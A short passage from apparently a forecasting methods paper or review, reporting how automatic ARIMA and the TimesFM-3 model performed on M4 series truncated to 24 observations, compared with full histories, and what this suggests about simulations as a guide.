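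Explanations drawn from simulations may carry over to real data better than rankings do. The simulations suggested that automatic classical methods struggle when they see only two seasonal cycles. Ebrahim and colleagues tested this on M4 by giving every method only the last 24 observations of each series. Automatic ARIMA's error was 1.175 and TimesFM-3's was 1.046, compared with 0.939 and 0.929 when both had the full history. They did not test the difference for significance, but it is in the direction expected from the simulations, even though the simulated rankings had not been a useful guide to results on the same series.
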